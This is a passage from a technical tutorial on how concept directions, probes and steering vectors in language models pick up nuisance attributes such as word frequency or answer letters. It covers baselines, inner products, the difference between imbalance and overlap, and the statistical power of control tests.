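| negative opinion, negation | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |

At 0.83, rewriting only what a review says about the food moves its "service" score most of the way to the opposite opinion.

### Signed and absolute averages

The average in step 3 keeps the signs, so opposite changes cancel. The changes of −0.2 for king/roi and +0.2 for queen/reine average to 0, but their absolute values average to 0.2. Using the direction to compare large groups of texts requires a small signed average. Using it to classify single texts also requires a small average absolute change.

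The absolute average is harder to interpret because random variation alone makes it positive. If the changes are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ, their absolute values average about 0.8σ. For probes that Klein trained on balanced restaurant reviews, the median signed shift in Qwen2.5-7B was 0.07 and the median absolute shift was 0.25. Random variation with a standard deviation of 0.31 would give the same 0.25 without any systematic effect.

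The placebo edits for these reviews had an absolute shift of only 0.06, but they replaced fewer words. Random shifts grow with the square root of the number of replaced words, so the food-sentence rewrites would have to replace about 17 times as many words as the placebo edits, (0.25/0.06)², for size alone to explain the difference. That seems too many for short rewrites, so some of the 0.25 shift is probably a real response to the food.

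The choice between signed and absolute averages makes little difference when contamination is strong. With 90 percent agreement in the training data, the two averages ranked the probes almost identically, with correlations of 0.92 or more. With balanced data, the rankings no longer agreed and in some settings were nearly reversed, so it makes sense to report both averages.

### What to compare the score with

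A nuisance shift of 0.1 could come from the nuisance, the change of wording, or noise in a short word list. Different baselines test these explanations.

| Baseline | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|
| placebo pairs on the same direction | whether the nuisance matters, or any edit of that size would do |
| random word pairs on the same direction | whether the change is large beside ordinary differences between words |
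| the control pairs on random directions | whether a meaningless direction would respond as strongly |
| the control pairs on pseudo-concept directions | whether the same averaging without a shared concept would respond as strongly |

Placebo pairs are the most useful of these for detecting contamination because they hold the direction fixed and remove only the nuisance from the comparison. In Klein's reviews, adding or removing a negation changed the scores of balanced probes by 0.07 to 0.09 in absolute terms, and placebo edits changed them by 0.03.

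Random word pairs provide a scale and little else. Write Σ for the covariance matrix Cov(γ). The difference between two words drawn at random has covariance 2Σ, so under the causal inner product the variance of its score is

cᵀΣ⁻¹ (2Σ) Σ⁻¹c = 2⟨c, c⟩ = 2

Projections of random pairs onto a concept direction of length one have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, no matter how contaminated the direction is. Random pairs also differ in frequency, topic and everything else, so a single control pair can fall well within their range even when the control pairs' projections mostly share a sign. The average of n control pairs should therefore be compared with averages of n random pairs, which have a standard deviation of √2/√n, or 0.25 for 32 pairs.

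Random directions are more common in work on steering. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) uses five random vectors of the same length as the steering vector and subtracts their effect from the steering vector's. Five were enough there because, in three of the four answer formats, the standardised effect was close to 5 and its standard deviation across the five draws was at most 0.20. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, set a stricter test. A direction for Paris must raise the log probability of Paris words relative to Tokyo words, the direction for Tokyo must do the reverse, and random directions must do neither.

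Random directions are a weak baseline for control pairs. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and any fixed vector is typically about 1/√4096, or 0.016. Word vectors vary far more along some directions than others, so any average of word differences leans towards those directions, whether or not the words share a concept.

Wu and colleagues compare their scores with scores from shuffled labels or pseudo-concepts. For a gender direction, one can swap the two words in a random half of the concept pairs, average again, and project the control pairs onto the result. This keeps the words and their noise but removes most of the gender and frequency differences that the pairs share. Wu and colleagues' results for single neurons that seemed highly selective for a concept show why this check is needed. In one model, selectivity was about 6 standard deviations on the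 data used to choose the neurons but about 2 on new data, where several concepts fell below the pseudo-concept level.

### How the inner product changes the score

Step 2 requires an inner product, and the Euclidean one (the ordinary sum of products) can give a different answer from the causal one. Two dimensions are enough to show this. Let the gender vector be u = (1, 0) and the frequency vector v = (1, 1), and suppose gender and frequency vary independently across the vocabulary, each with variance 1. Then

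Cov(γ) = uuᵀ + vvᵀ = [2 1; 1 1], with inverse [1 −1; −1 2]

where a semicolon separates the rows. The Euclidean inner product of u and v is 1, and the causal inner product is uᵀCov(γ)⁻¹v = 0. The table gives the nuisance shift for three directions, each of the form u + gv. The gap Δ is the score of a pure gender change under the same inner product.

| Direction | Frequency gap g | Euclidean shift | Causal shift |
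|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (1.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.5 |
| (0.5, −0.5) | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

The Euclidean version gives a large shift for balanced pairs and no shift for a list in which the female words are more common. The causal version recovers the gap in each case.

It does so because the two attributes vary equally in this vocabulary. If the variance of frequency were 4 instead of 1, the causal shift for the direction (1.5, 0.5) would fall from 0.5 to 0.125, even though the gap in the concept pairs would be the same. Every word has a frequency but few words have a gender, so frequency may well vary more than gender in a real vocabulary. In that case, the causal shift can be small even when the pairs are badly balanced.

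Some evidence suggests that the causal version fits language models better. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks vectors down into many separate features, on a model's unembedding vectors. When the vectors were not first rescaled by their covariance, the features had no coherent meaning. This judgement is based on examples and concerns a whole dictionary of features, not the score of one control list.

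### Inner products among 27 concepts

Park and colleagues computed the causal inner product for all 351 pairs of their 27 concept directions in LLaMA-2. Each direction has length one, so the result is a cosine, and they show its absolute value. Most values are close to zero. The larger ones cluster among related concepts, such as the ten for verb forms and the four for languages.

One of the 351 entries compares male⇒female with frequent⇒infrequent, but the published table shows it only as a colour, without a number. Park and colleagues write that frequency has high values under the Euclidean inner product with many concepts that should be independent of it, and that these values are much smaller under the causal inner product. English⇒French has low Euclidean values with the other language directions, but high causal values with French⇒German and French⇒Spanish, which also involve French.

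In LLaMA-2, the Euclidean inner product nonetheless made most separable concepts roughly orthogonal, which surprised the researchers. In Gemma-2B, it did not capture the concepts' meaning at all, while the causal inner product still worked. They suggest this is because Gemma uses the same vectors to represent input words and to predict output words. A Euclidean score that looks sensible in one model may therefore be useless in another.

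Multiplying the signed cosine by ‖m‖/Δ gives the nuisance shift, where ‖m‖ is the length of the control list's mean difference m and Δ is the concept gap. A given cosine therefore means a larger shift when ‖m‖ is large or Δ is small. In the three-axis example, the cosine between the gender direction and the frequency axis is 0.432 and the shift is 0.5. Because cosine is symmetric, a high value for gender and frequency could mean either that the female words on one list are rarer or that the rare words on the other list are more female.

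*When Language Representations Interact* applies the same measure to Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. It covers 28 bilingual directions, one for each pair of eight languages, and three other concepts, including gender. Most pairs of directions with no language in common are nearly orthogonal. The exceptions tend to involve related languages, and directions that include German overlap with capitalisation, as they do in LLaMA-2.

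High values between directions that share a language need no such explanation. If all eight languages were equally far apart, English⇒French and English⇒German would still have a cosine of 0.5, because both subtract English. Of the 378 pairs of bilingual directions, 168 share a language.

The low values are less informative than they look because rescaling by the covariance can make most directions nearly orthogonal in a high-dimensional space. The study concedes this, and *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues it at length.

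Both studies also projected whole contexts. Park and colleagues took random passages from French and Spanish Wikipedia and found that the male⇒female direction did not distinguish them, while French⇒Spanish did. *When Language Representations Interact* found the same in Qwen3-4B. These comparisons are an informal control test with language as the nuisance. But the passages are not translations of each other, so their scores vary widely for many reasons besides language, and overlapping histograms can hide a small shift.

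### What the projection predicts about steering

The projection of a control pair also predicts a side effect of steering. The log odds between two words a and b are λ·(γ(b) − γ(a)), where λ is the context vector. Adding a vector w with strength α replaces λ by λ + αw, so the log odds become

(λ + αw)·(γ(b) − γ(a)) = λ·(γ(b) − γ(a)) + αw·(γ(b) − γ(a))

The last term is the whole change, and this is exact for any strength. The term doesn't contain λ, so it is the same in every context.

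The inner product to use for steering depends on which vector is added. Adding α times the concept direction c has a side effect on a control pair equal to α times the pair's Euclidean score. Park and colleagues instead add α times Cov(γ)⁻¹c, which makes the side effect α times the causal score. In both cases, the nuisance shift is the average side effect on the control pairs divided by the intended effect on a pure gender pair. If the shift is 0.5, steering that multiplies the odds of "female" by 100 also multiplies the odds of the rarer word by 100^0.5, or 10. If the shift is 0.1, it multiplies the odds of the rarer word by only about 1.6.

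Using more prompts therefore adds nothing to such a test. Park and colleagues plotted the log odds of "King" over "king" for 15 contexts. Algebraically, the shift must be the same in all 15, so the plot shows the same inner product 15 times. Testing 15 different word pairs would have been more informative.

The exact result applies to the odds between the two words in a pair, but not to the probability of either word. Suppose "king" has a probability of 0.6, "queen" 0.3 and "the" 0.1, and steering raises the score of "the" by 2. The odds of "king" over "queen" stay at two to one, but their probabilities fall to 0.37 and 0.18 as the probability of "the" rises to 0.45.

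Park and colleagues make the same objection to judging steering by differences between scores in their later work on softmax geometry. When they steered Gemma-3-4B from plain verbs towards third-person forms in a sentence ending "to build and", the unrelated word "to" gained a large share of the probability along the way. They therefore also track the total probability of all the words in their concept pairs, which should stay constant.

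Even the words one steers towards can lose probability. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) prove this in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* for a simplified model whose scores are linear in α, as in the derivation above. As α increases, the probability of most words rises to a peak and then falls, because the few words whose scores rise fastest take a growing share of the probability. Words outside the target concept peak earlier than words within it. The log odds of every pair still change linearly with α.

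### Why the prediction fails at earlier layers

The derivation applies only when w is added after the model's last normalisation step. Most steering happens earlier, in the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads and adds to. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) approximates the effect on the word scores as αJ(x)w, where J(x) is a matrix that depends on the context x. This approximation holds only for small changes, because attention, further processing layers and normalisation lie between the steered layer and the output. A control pair's side effect therefore varies with the context, and no single inner product predicts it.

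The final normalisation alone is enough to break the exact result. It divides the residual stream by a factor S that is proportional to its length. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, derive what happens to a word's score when this factor changes from S to S′. Applied to the log odds of a pair, their formula is

change = (S/S′ − 1) × old log odds + (S/S′) × projection

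where the projection is what the exact result would have predicted. Suppose a control pair has a projection of zero, its rare word starts with log odds of −2 against the common one, and steering makes S ten percent larger. The log odds rise by 0.18. Rare words usually start out less probable than their common synonyms, so any vector that lengthens the residual stream can look as if it favoured rare words. Random vectors of the same length, added at the same layer, should lengthen it by a similar amount, and subtracting their effect removes much of this error.

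Later layers can also counteract a change. Rushing and Nanda replaced the output of single attention heads (the parts of a layer that move information between positions in the text) with output from unrelated text. In Pythia-1B, across a million tokens, the score of the correct next word often fell by less than the head's direct contribution to it, because later parts of the model made up some of the loss. For some words they overcorrected. The researchers attribute perhaps 30 percent of this repair to the normalisation factor. They replaced head outputs instead of adding a steering vector, so the effect may differ in size under steering, but steered activations pass through the same normalisation and later layers.

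How well steering works depends on the layer. Wu and colleagues found that it worked best about 80 percent of the way through the Qwen3 models, and that increasing its strength increased the effect only up to a point. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) chooses the layer by applying the unembedding matrix to intermediate states and checking where the concept is already readable as output. Steering at that layer changed answers from London to Paris in two small models, while steering at the middle layer had no effect.

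At an earlier layer, one has to measure the side effect by running the model. For each context, one records the log odds of the control pairs and of balanced concept pairs, with and without the steering vector. The average change in the control pairs divided by the average change in the concept pairs is a nuisance shift for the model's output. Unlike the version at the final layer, this ratio depends on the contexts, the layer and the steering strength, so all three need to be reported with it.

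## When the test is positive: unbalanced pairs or overlapping directions

A nuisance shift of 0.5 for word frequency can have two causes. The concept pairs may be unbalanced, as in the three-axis example, where the female words are rarer than their partners. A better word list fixes this. Or the pairs may be balanced, but the model's own vectors for gender and rarity point partly the same way. This is overlap, a nonzero inner product between the true concept vector and a nuisance vector, and changing the word list has no effect on it.

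### Why one shift cannot separate them

Let u be the concept vector and v the nuisance vector, both of length one, and let r be their cosine. If the concept pairs have an average nuisance gap of g, their mean difference is u + gv. A control pair changes the nuisance alone, so it scores ⟨u + gv, v⟩ = r + g. A change in the concept alone scores ⟨u + gv, u⟩ = 1 + gr. The nuisance shift is therefore

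(r + g) / (1 + gr)

Swapping r and g leaves the shift unchanged. The shift is 0.5 if the gap is 0.5 and the directions don't overlap, or if the pairs are balanced and the cosine is 0.5. Adding control pairs makes the estimate more precise, but we still can't distinguish the two cases.

Changing the concept pairs can, because g belongs to the list and r belongs to the model.

| Frequency gap g in the concept pairs | Shift with r = 0 | Shift with r = 0.5 |
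|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

Re-estimating the direction on balanced pairs brings the original shift of 0.5 to zero if it came from imbalance, and leaves it at 0.5 if it came from overlap. When both contribute, the shift falls from 0.8 to 0.5, so any shift left after balancing comes from overlap. The last row shows that the two effects can also cancel.

Balancing the list often means dropping pairs, and the shift may change by chance because the list is shorter. If dropping 5 of 11 pairs leaves a balanced list of 6, the fair comparison is with the shifts from random lists of 6 pairs drawn from the same 11. A shift that remains after balancing may also come from the control pairs themselves, if their rare words differ from the common ones in tone as well as frequency.

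### Why the cosine of two estimated directions is not enough

Computing the cosine between the concept direction and a direction for the nuisance is no substitute for the second estimate, because imbalance in the data can make two estimated directions similar even when the model represents the attributes separately. *ICON decomposition* (2026) describes a case from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, in which beards and neckties appear almost exclusively on men. Directions trained for the two attributes nearly coincide, and steering an image generator towards neckties also adds facial hair.

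Suppose u and v are orthogonal unit vectors, and each estimated direction contains a share g of the other vector, so that the estimates are u + gv and v + gu. Their cosine is 2g/(1 + g²), which is 0.8 for g = 0.5. Measuring the overlap between u and v therefore requires estimating each direction with the other attribute held fixed.

Overlap also depends on the inner product. The causal inner product makes attributes orthogonal if they vary independently across the vocabulary, so a causal shift that survives balancing suggests that they do not. Its sign is then the opposite of what one might expect. Write T for the concept and N for the nuisance, and suppose that the rest of the variation in the word vectors lies along other directions and is unrelated to both. With balanced pairs, the causal shift is

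−Cov(T, N) / Var(N)

If female words tend to be rarer in the vocabulary, the covariance is positive and the shift is negative, so the rarer word in a control pair scores as less female. This happens because the inverse covariance corrects for the association between gender and rarity in the vocabulary. Only rarity changes in a control pair, so the shift comes entirely from that correction.

### Klein's experiment with controlled imbalance

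Klein ran the re-estimation test on a large scale, with the edited texts and filters described earlier. The language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, stayed fixed, while the nuisance agreed with the target in 50, 70 or 90 percent of the training texts. At 90 percent, for example, nine in ten reviews with good service also praised the food, and nine in ten with bad service criticised the food. These percentages correspond to gaps g of 0, 0.4 and 0.8.

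Klein built 70 standard probes for each of the four settings, using ten recipes at each of seven layers. One recipe was the difference between the class means. Five were logistic regressions with different amounts of regularisation, and four used partial least squares, which finds a few directions that vary together with the label. None used nuisance labels, and Klein fitted each on three training samples.

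The wide ranges given earlier for equally accurate probes, such as 0.54 to 0.83 for the opinion of the service in Qwen, come from training at 90 percent agreement. That range covers nine probes, all statistically indistinguishable from the best, which had an AUROC of 0.966. For surgeon or nurse, 65 of the 70 probes matched the best AUROC of 0.998. Picking the most accurate probe does not reliably protect against nuisance shift, because the rank correlation between accuracy and nuisance shift ranged from −0.61 to +0.38, depending on the setting and model.

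The next table gives the shifts in Qwen at each level of agreement, for probes whose AUROC was within 0.01 of the best.

| Target and nuisance | 50% agreement | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| opinion of service, opinion of food | 0.02 to 0.28 | 0.15 to 0.54 | 0.46 to 0.89 |
| surgeon or nurse, gender | −0.04 to 0.05 | 0.01 to 0.14 | 0.09 to 0.42 |
| negative opinion, first person | −0.01 to 0.03 | 0.02 to 0.08 | 0.11 to 0.25 |
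| negative opinion, negation | −0.06 to 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.03 | 0.03 to 0.12 |

In three of the four settings, the shift almost disappears when the training data are balanced, so imbalance was the main cause. In the original biographies, 85 percent of the surgeons are men and 91 percent of the nurses are women, so training on them without balancing will give results close to those in the 90 percent column.

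The damage is plain in reviews where the two opinions conflict. A service probe should rank a review with good service and bad food above one with bad service and good food. On such reviews, where guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5, the near-best probes in Qwen scored 0.84 to 0.90 after balanced training but only 0.44 to 0.69 after training at 90 percent.

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, found a similar pattern with artificial sentences. They generated sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, then increased the correlation between pairs of these attributes in the training data. The probes identified the attributes equally well up to a correlation of about 0.5 and less well above that. Klein's 70 and 90 percent correspond to correlations of 0.4 and 0.8.

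### First person and negation

The two Amazon settings use the same reviews and the same target, so they can be compared. In ordinary reviews, negation occurs in 64 percent of the negative ones and 30 percent of the positive ones, while the first person is about equally common in both, at 66 and 68 percent. If a probe depended on a nuisance because that attribute is naturally associated with the target, negation should have a larger effect than the first person.

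Klein found the reverse. At 90 percent agreement, the median shift among the more accurate probes was 0.12 to 0.17 for the first person and 0.05 to 0.06 for negation. Part of the difference arises because the shift for negation started below zero. With balanced training, removing a negation moved scores slightly towards a negative opinion, probably because the edits sharpened the opinion. The increase from balanced to unbalanced training is a fairer measure, and it was 0.11 to 0.16 for the first person and 0.09 to 0.11 for negation. The shift therefore depended on the training sample, and the probes picked up an attribute with no natural link to the target at least as readily as one with such a link.

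### The overlap in restaurant reviews

Restaurant reviews are the exception in the table, since some of the near-best probes in Qwen still had a shift of up to 0.28 after balanced training. Klein therefore compared the service direction with a food direction estimated among reviews with the same opinion of the service. The cosines between them were 0.65 to 0.83, and roughly predicted how far the balanced mean-difference directions would respond to the food edits, with an average error of 0.11. In this setting, the vectors overlap and unbalanced training adds to the effect.

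The overlap affected the logistic probes much less. With the layer and regularisation chosen on separate data, the logistic probe for service had a shift of 0.13 in Qwen and 0.00 in Gemma after balanced training, compared with 0.83 and 0.63 after training at 90 percent. A shift of zero is compatible with a cosine of at least 0.65 because training can fit a classifier direction that avoids the nuisance vector, while a mean difference cannot be adjusted in this way.

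How far a classifier avoids the nuisance depends on the noise. Fisher's linear discriminant, a standard classifier that separates two classes as widely as possible relative to the spread within them, has a simple solution here. With balanced data, noise of variance σ² in every direction and a nuisance of variance τ², its nuisance shift is

rσ² / (σ² + τ²(1 − r²))

A nuisance that is present in half of the texts has τ² = 0.25. With r = 0.5, the shift is 0.03 when σ² is 0.01 and 0.42 when σ² is 1. When there is little noise, the classifier's direction can rotate away from the nuisance with almost no loss of accuracy. When there is a lot, rotating away would lose useful signal, so the direction keeps most of the overlap. A shift near zero from a balanced classifier is therefore not evidence that the two vectors are orthogonal. The mean difference is a better test of whether they overlap.

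### Varying the two causes separately

The true vectors are unknown in real text, so Klein also generated artificial 256-dimensional data in which each point is Tu + Nv plus noise. Klein could change the cosine of u and v and the agreement of T and N one at a time. A nuisance edit in this data adds or subtracts v.

With orthogonal vectors, the nuisance shift of every standard probe rose from about 0 at 50 percent agreement to about 0.75 at 90 percent. The formula for the mean difference predicts 0.8 at 90 percent, where the gap is 0.8 and r is 0. With balanced data, increasing the overlap across the range of cosines tested raised the shift by 0.83 to 0.87 but changed AUROC by at most 0.03. Either imbalance or overlap alone can therefore produce a large shift.

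In the artificial data, unlike in the restaurant reviews, the logistic probes picked up almost as much of the overlap as the mean difference did. Klein attributes this to the weak signal in the artificial data. The formula for Fisher's discriminant also predicts this effect of a weak signal, but it can match Klein's results only roughly because the noise was stronger in some directions than in others.

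### Changing how often "he" occurs

Researchers had already separated imbalance from overlap in older word embeddings, which take little enough compute to retrain on an altered corpus. In *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022) deleted random sentences containing "he" from Wikipedia, reducing its count from 11.8 million to one million, then 100,000, then 10,000. The count of "she" stayed between 3.3 and 3.5 million. They retrained the embeddings each time and scored 4,384 words by their cosine similarity with "she" minus their cosine similarity with "he". Because the deletions were random, "he" kept appearing in the same kinds of contexts.

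The scores changed anyway, and differently for each of the three training methods. GloVe was affected most. As "he" became rarer, common words scored as more female and uncommon words as more male. Once "he" was rare enough, "war" and "battle" could score as more female than "hostess", and "lioness" as more male than "wrestler". With FastText, all words eventually scored as female. With skip-gram, the method behind the original word2vec embeddings, the scores changed mainly for the most frequent words.

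The researchers repeated the experiment, this time making "she" less frequent. GloVe and skip-gram behaved as expected, but FastText did not, and they have no explanation. Similar distortions appeared for "african" and "european" and for "rich" and "poor". Wang and colleagues also saw their gender differences change when they doubled the sentences containing "daughter", as they had with "boy".

These experiments change g for a direction built from a single pair. In the original corpus, "he" is about three times as common as "she". In the most extreme version, "she" is about 330 times as common as "he", so the log-frequency gap goes from 1.2 in favor of "he" to 5.8 in favor of "she". Overlap between gender and frequency should hardly depend on the count of one word, so it cannot account for such movements. Retraining alters every vector a little, though, and a single pair is more exposed than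 an average over many, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about a direction built from 11 pairs in a modern language model.

### Does a steering vector follow the letter or the meaning?

*What Does Activation Steering Control?* examines a case in which the nuisance changes in every concept pair. The task is to classify behaviour as taboo, normal or expected in a given situation. Cooking on a boat, for example, is taboo for the engineer and expected for the chef. The prompt lists the options as A for taboo, B for normal and C for expected. To get a direction from taboo to expected, the researchers took the difference between the model's internal vectors just before it answers, and averaged it over up to 2,048 pairs. But in every pair, the letter the model is about to produce also changes from A to C, so the direction could represent the meaning, the letter or a mixture.

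They then froze the direction and reassigned the letters. If A now stands for expected, a direction that represents the meaning should favour A, and one that represents the letter should still favour C. Under the original assignment, steering raised the log-likelihood of the target answer relative to its opposite by 4.63, averaged over four models. Under each of the five other assignments, steering favoured the old letters more than the intended meanings, with changes of 3.00 to 4.13 for the letters and −0.97 to 2.18 for the meanings.

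A larger test also replaced the letters with X, Y and Z or with digits, and changed the order of the lines. The effect belonged to the letter, or its counterpart in the new set, more than to the line on which it stood, and it was weaker with the new symbols. The models differed, however:

| Model | Effect on the meaning | Effect on the old letter | Letter minus meaning | The same after balancing |
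|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.20 | 1.55 | −0.65 | −2.96 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.48 | −0.17 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.35 | 2.02 | 1.67 | 0.17 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.82 | −0.86 |

The last column is the re-estimation test. The researchers computed a direction under each of the six possible assignments and averaged them. Going from taboo to expected means going from A to C in one assignment and from C to A in another, so the letters cancel across all six. The balanced direction followed the meaning more than the letter in three models, and in Mistral the two were nearly even. Under the original assignment, the gain from steering fell from 4.62 to 1.26, so most of it had come from the letter. When the model had to answer with the words instead of the letters, the gain rose from 2.85 to 3.91. Imbalance was clearly the main problem, although the balanced direction was tested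 on the same six assignments used to compute it.

The component of the original direction to which the choice of letter is most sensitive made up only 15 percent of the direction's squared length but kept 96 percent of the letter effect. A nuisance can therefore influence the output much more than its share of a direction's squared length suggests.

This imbalance is easy to introduce. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) uses a common recipe in which both texts of a pair contain the same question but end in different answer tokens. If some answer tokens match the behaviour more often than others, the direction will contain the token as well as the behaviour.

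### Results depend on the layer

An unbalanced attribute can enter the direction only if the layer encodes it. In the answer-letter test, the direction followed the meaning slightly more than the letter halfway through the models, but then followed the letter more from about 60 percent of the way onwards. On another dataset, with statements labelled bad, ok or good, steering followed the meaning more than the letter under all five reassignments. This may be partly because the researchers mostly used earlier layers for that dataset.

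The order can also be reversed, with the nuisance dominating in early layers. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) compares a general truth direction with one that works for affirmative statements but gives the opposite answer for negated ones. At layer 7, the direction that depends on negation accounted for about 38 percent of the variance related to truth, and the general one for about 10 percent. By the middle layers, the general direction accounted for more. Pairs made only of affirmative statements would therefore give a badly contaminated truth direction at layer 7 and a much better one in the middle layers. Both the original and the balanced estimate need to come from the layer where the direction will be used.

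### When overlap reflects a real relation

Imbalance is always an error because it comes from the choice of examples, whereas overlap is a property of the model and may exist for a good reason. A large overlap, such as the cosine of at least 0.65 between the directions for opinions of food and service, is unlikely to be an accident, since random directions in a space with so many dimensions are almost orthogonal.

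Those two attributes plausibly share some meaning, since praising the food and praising the service both express approval. Suppose each vector is the sum of a common part for general approval and a part of its own, with all these parts at right angles to one another. The cosine then equals the common part's share of the squared length, which would be between about two thirds and five sixths. A "service" direction like this would mostly measure whether the reviewer was pleased. This explanation fits the numbers, but Klein did not test it.

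Some overlaps also match the way people associate attributes. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) compared survey ratings of 301 words on 28 scales with the words' projections on 28 corresponding directions in three Gemma 3 models. The correlations between scales were similar in the ratings and the projections. Overlap may also be useful to a network. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) finds that when features tend to occur together, a network can arrange them so that each helps to reconstruct the other.

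To find out whether an overlap reflects a real relation, one can look for the relation outside the vectors, in human ratings or in counts. Valentini and colleagues did this for gender and frequency by comparing embedding scores with a measure based on how often words occur near male and female words. In the same Wikipedia text, the embedding scores depended on word frequency, but the count-based measure showed no clear dependence. The apparent maleness of common words in that corpus was therefore an artefact of the embeddings.

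Overlap between the food and service directions can bias a measurement of service even if good food and good service really do tend to go together. Suppose two restaurants have equally good service, but the share of reviews that praise the food is 40 percentage points higher at one of them. With a nuisance shift of 0.5, that restaurant's average service score will be higher by 0.2 of the gap between bad and good service. The overlap helps, however, if the aim is to guess the service at a restaurant whose reviews mention only the food, as long as food and service go together there too.

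Two features can have similar directions without causing harm if they are never active in the same input. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) calls such an overlap unrealised. A control pair could still reveal it, so it is worth checking whether the nuisance varies at all in the texts to be scored.

### Reading a concept and changing it

When the concept and nuisance vectors overlap, the best direction for measuring the concept differs from the best one for changing it. Suppose the concept vector is u = (1, 0) and the nuisance vector is v = (0.5, 0.87), which have a cosine of 0.5. The direction n = (0.87, −0.5) is at right angles to v, so adding v leaves the score along n unchanged, while adding u raises it by 0.87. But n equals 1.15u − 0.58v, so adding n to a model's internal vector raises the concept and also lowers the nuisance by half as much, whereas adding u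 changes only the concept.

*The Geometry of Truth* (2023) draws this distinction for directions that separate true statements from false ones. Logistic regression can miss the truth direction even when another feature varies independently of truth, because it tilts away from any feature whose direction is not orthogonal to the truth direction. The study therefore uses the difference of means, adding a correction based on the covariance when classifying data like the training data. The resulting probes were about as accurate as logistic regression, and their directions had more influence on the model's output. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) describes the same distinction geometrically. The direction in which a concept moves the points matches the direction perpendicular to the class boundary only in the ideal case.

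For word vectors at the last layer, the roles are reversed because a pair's projection onto the added vector determines the side effect. Adding u would shift the control pair's log odds half as much as the concept pair's, while adding n would not change the control pair's log odds.

At earlier layers, the outcome depends on how the rest of the model uses the two vectors, and measurements suggest side effects are common. In *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, changing a word's position along one direction also changed the model's judgements on other scales. The change was larger when the cosine between the directions was larger. For the most closely aligned pairs in the smallest model, the average side effect was 10 percentage points. Mueller and colleagues steered features that each responded mainly to one attribute. Steering one feature still often changed several attributes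 of the output, although the features hardly interacted with each other.

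## When the test finds nothing: how much contamination it can miss

Suppose 30 frequency control pairs give an average nuisance shift of 0.05 of the concept gap on a gender direction, and a significance test gives p = 0.65. The direction may still respond to frequency. If the shifts of single pairs have a standard deviation of 0.6, the 95 percent confidence interval for the average shift runs from −0.16 to 0.26. That range includes zero, but it also includes a gain of a quarter of the concept gap for the rarer word.

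Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, described this mistake in medical research, where a p-value above 5 percent counts as "not significant" by convention. They thought misreading such results as evidence of no effect was a far greater problem than overrating effects that are significant but too small to matter.

### How many pairs the test needs

The power of a test is the probability that it comes out significant when there is a real shift of a given size. With n independent pairs whose shifts have standard deviation σ, the average has a standard error of σ/√n. At the two-sided 5 percent level, 80 percent power requires a true mean shift of at least

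(1.96 + 0.84) × σ/√n

An estimate is significant if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true mean is 0.84 standard errors beyond that threshold, or 2.8 from zero, 80 percent of estimates will be significant. With σ = 0.6 and 30 pairs, the smallest shift the test detects that reliably is 2.8 × 0.6/√30, or about 0.31. Detecting a shift of 0.1 equally reliably takes (2.8 × 0.6/0.1)², or about 282 pairs.

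This normal approximation treats the average as normally distributed and σ as known, which is reasonable for 30 pairs but optimistic for short lists. For 11 pairs it gives a shift of 0.51, while a t-test, which estimates σ from the same pairs, needs about 0.56.

The value of 0.6 for σ is made up, and the real one has to come from the development set. Halving σ cuts the number of control pairs needed to a quarter. Part of σ comes from the concept direction, because chance resemblances between the words in the concept pairs and those in the control pairs add a random amount to every score. The variance of this amount is inversely proportional to the number of concept pairs. If this were the main source of noise, lengthening the gender list from 11 pairs to 52 would reduce σ from 0.6 to about 0.28, and the test would need 60 control pairs instead of 282.

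### Showing that a shift is small

Whereas a significance test assumes that the shift is zero, an equivalence test assumes that it is large unless the data rule that out. The researcher first chooses a margin, the largest shift that would be harmless in use, and then runs two one-sided tests. With a margin of 0.1, one tests whether the data reject a shift of −0.1 or lower, and the other whether they reject a shift of 0.1 or higher. At the 5 percent level, both tests reject exactly when the 90 percent confidence interval lies between −0.1 and 0.1.

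That interval extends 1.645σ/√n to each side of the estimate. With σ = 0.6, even an estimate of exactly zero needs at least 98 pairs for the interval to fit inside the margin. In practice the estimate will differ from zero, so 98 pairs will nearly always be too few. An 80 percent chance of passing requires about 310 pairs if the true shift is zero and about 890 if it is 0.05.

| Control pairs | Shift detected with 80% power | Smallest margin that an estimate of zero can establish |
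|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| 30 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| 98 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| 282 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

With this much noise, a test using Park and colleagues' list of 32 common and uncommon synonyms could establish a margin no smaller than 0.17.

Researchers should choose the margin based on the intended use, before looking at any scores. If the words to be scored differ by up to 3 units of log frequency and a total error of 0.1 is acceptable, the margin is 0.033 per unit. A shift can be statistically significant but harmless. With 1,000 pairs, an estimate of 0.05 differs significantly from zero, but its 90 percent interval, 0.02 to 0.08, lies within a margin of 0.1.

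### Pairs that share a word

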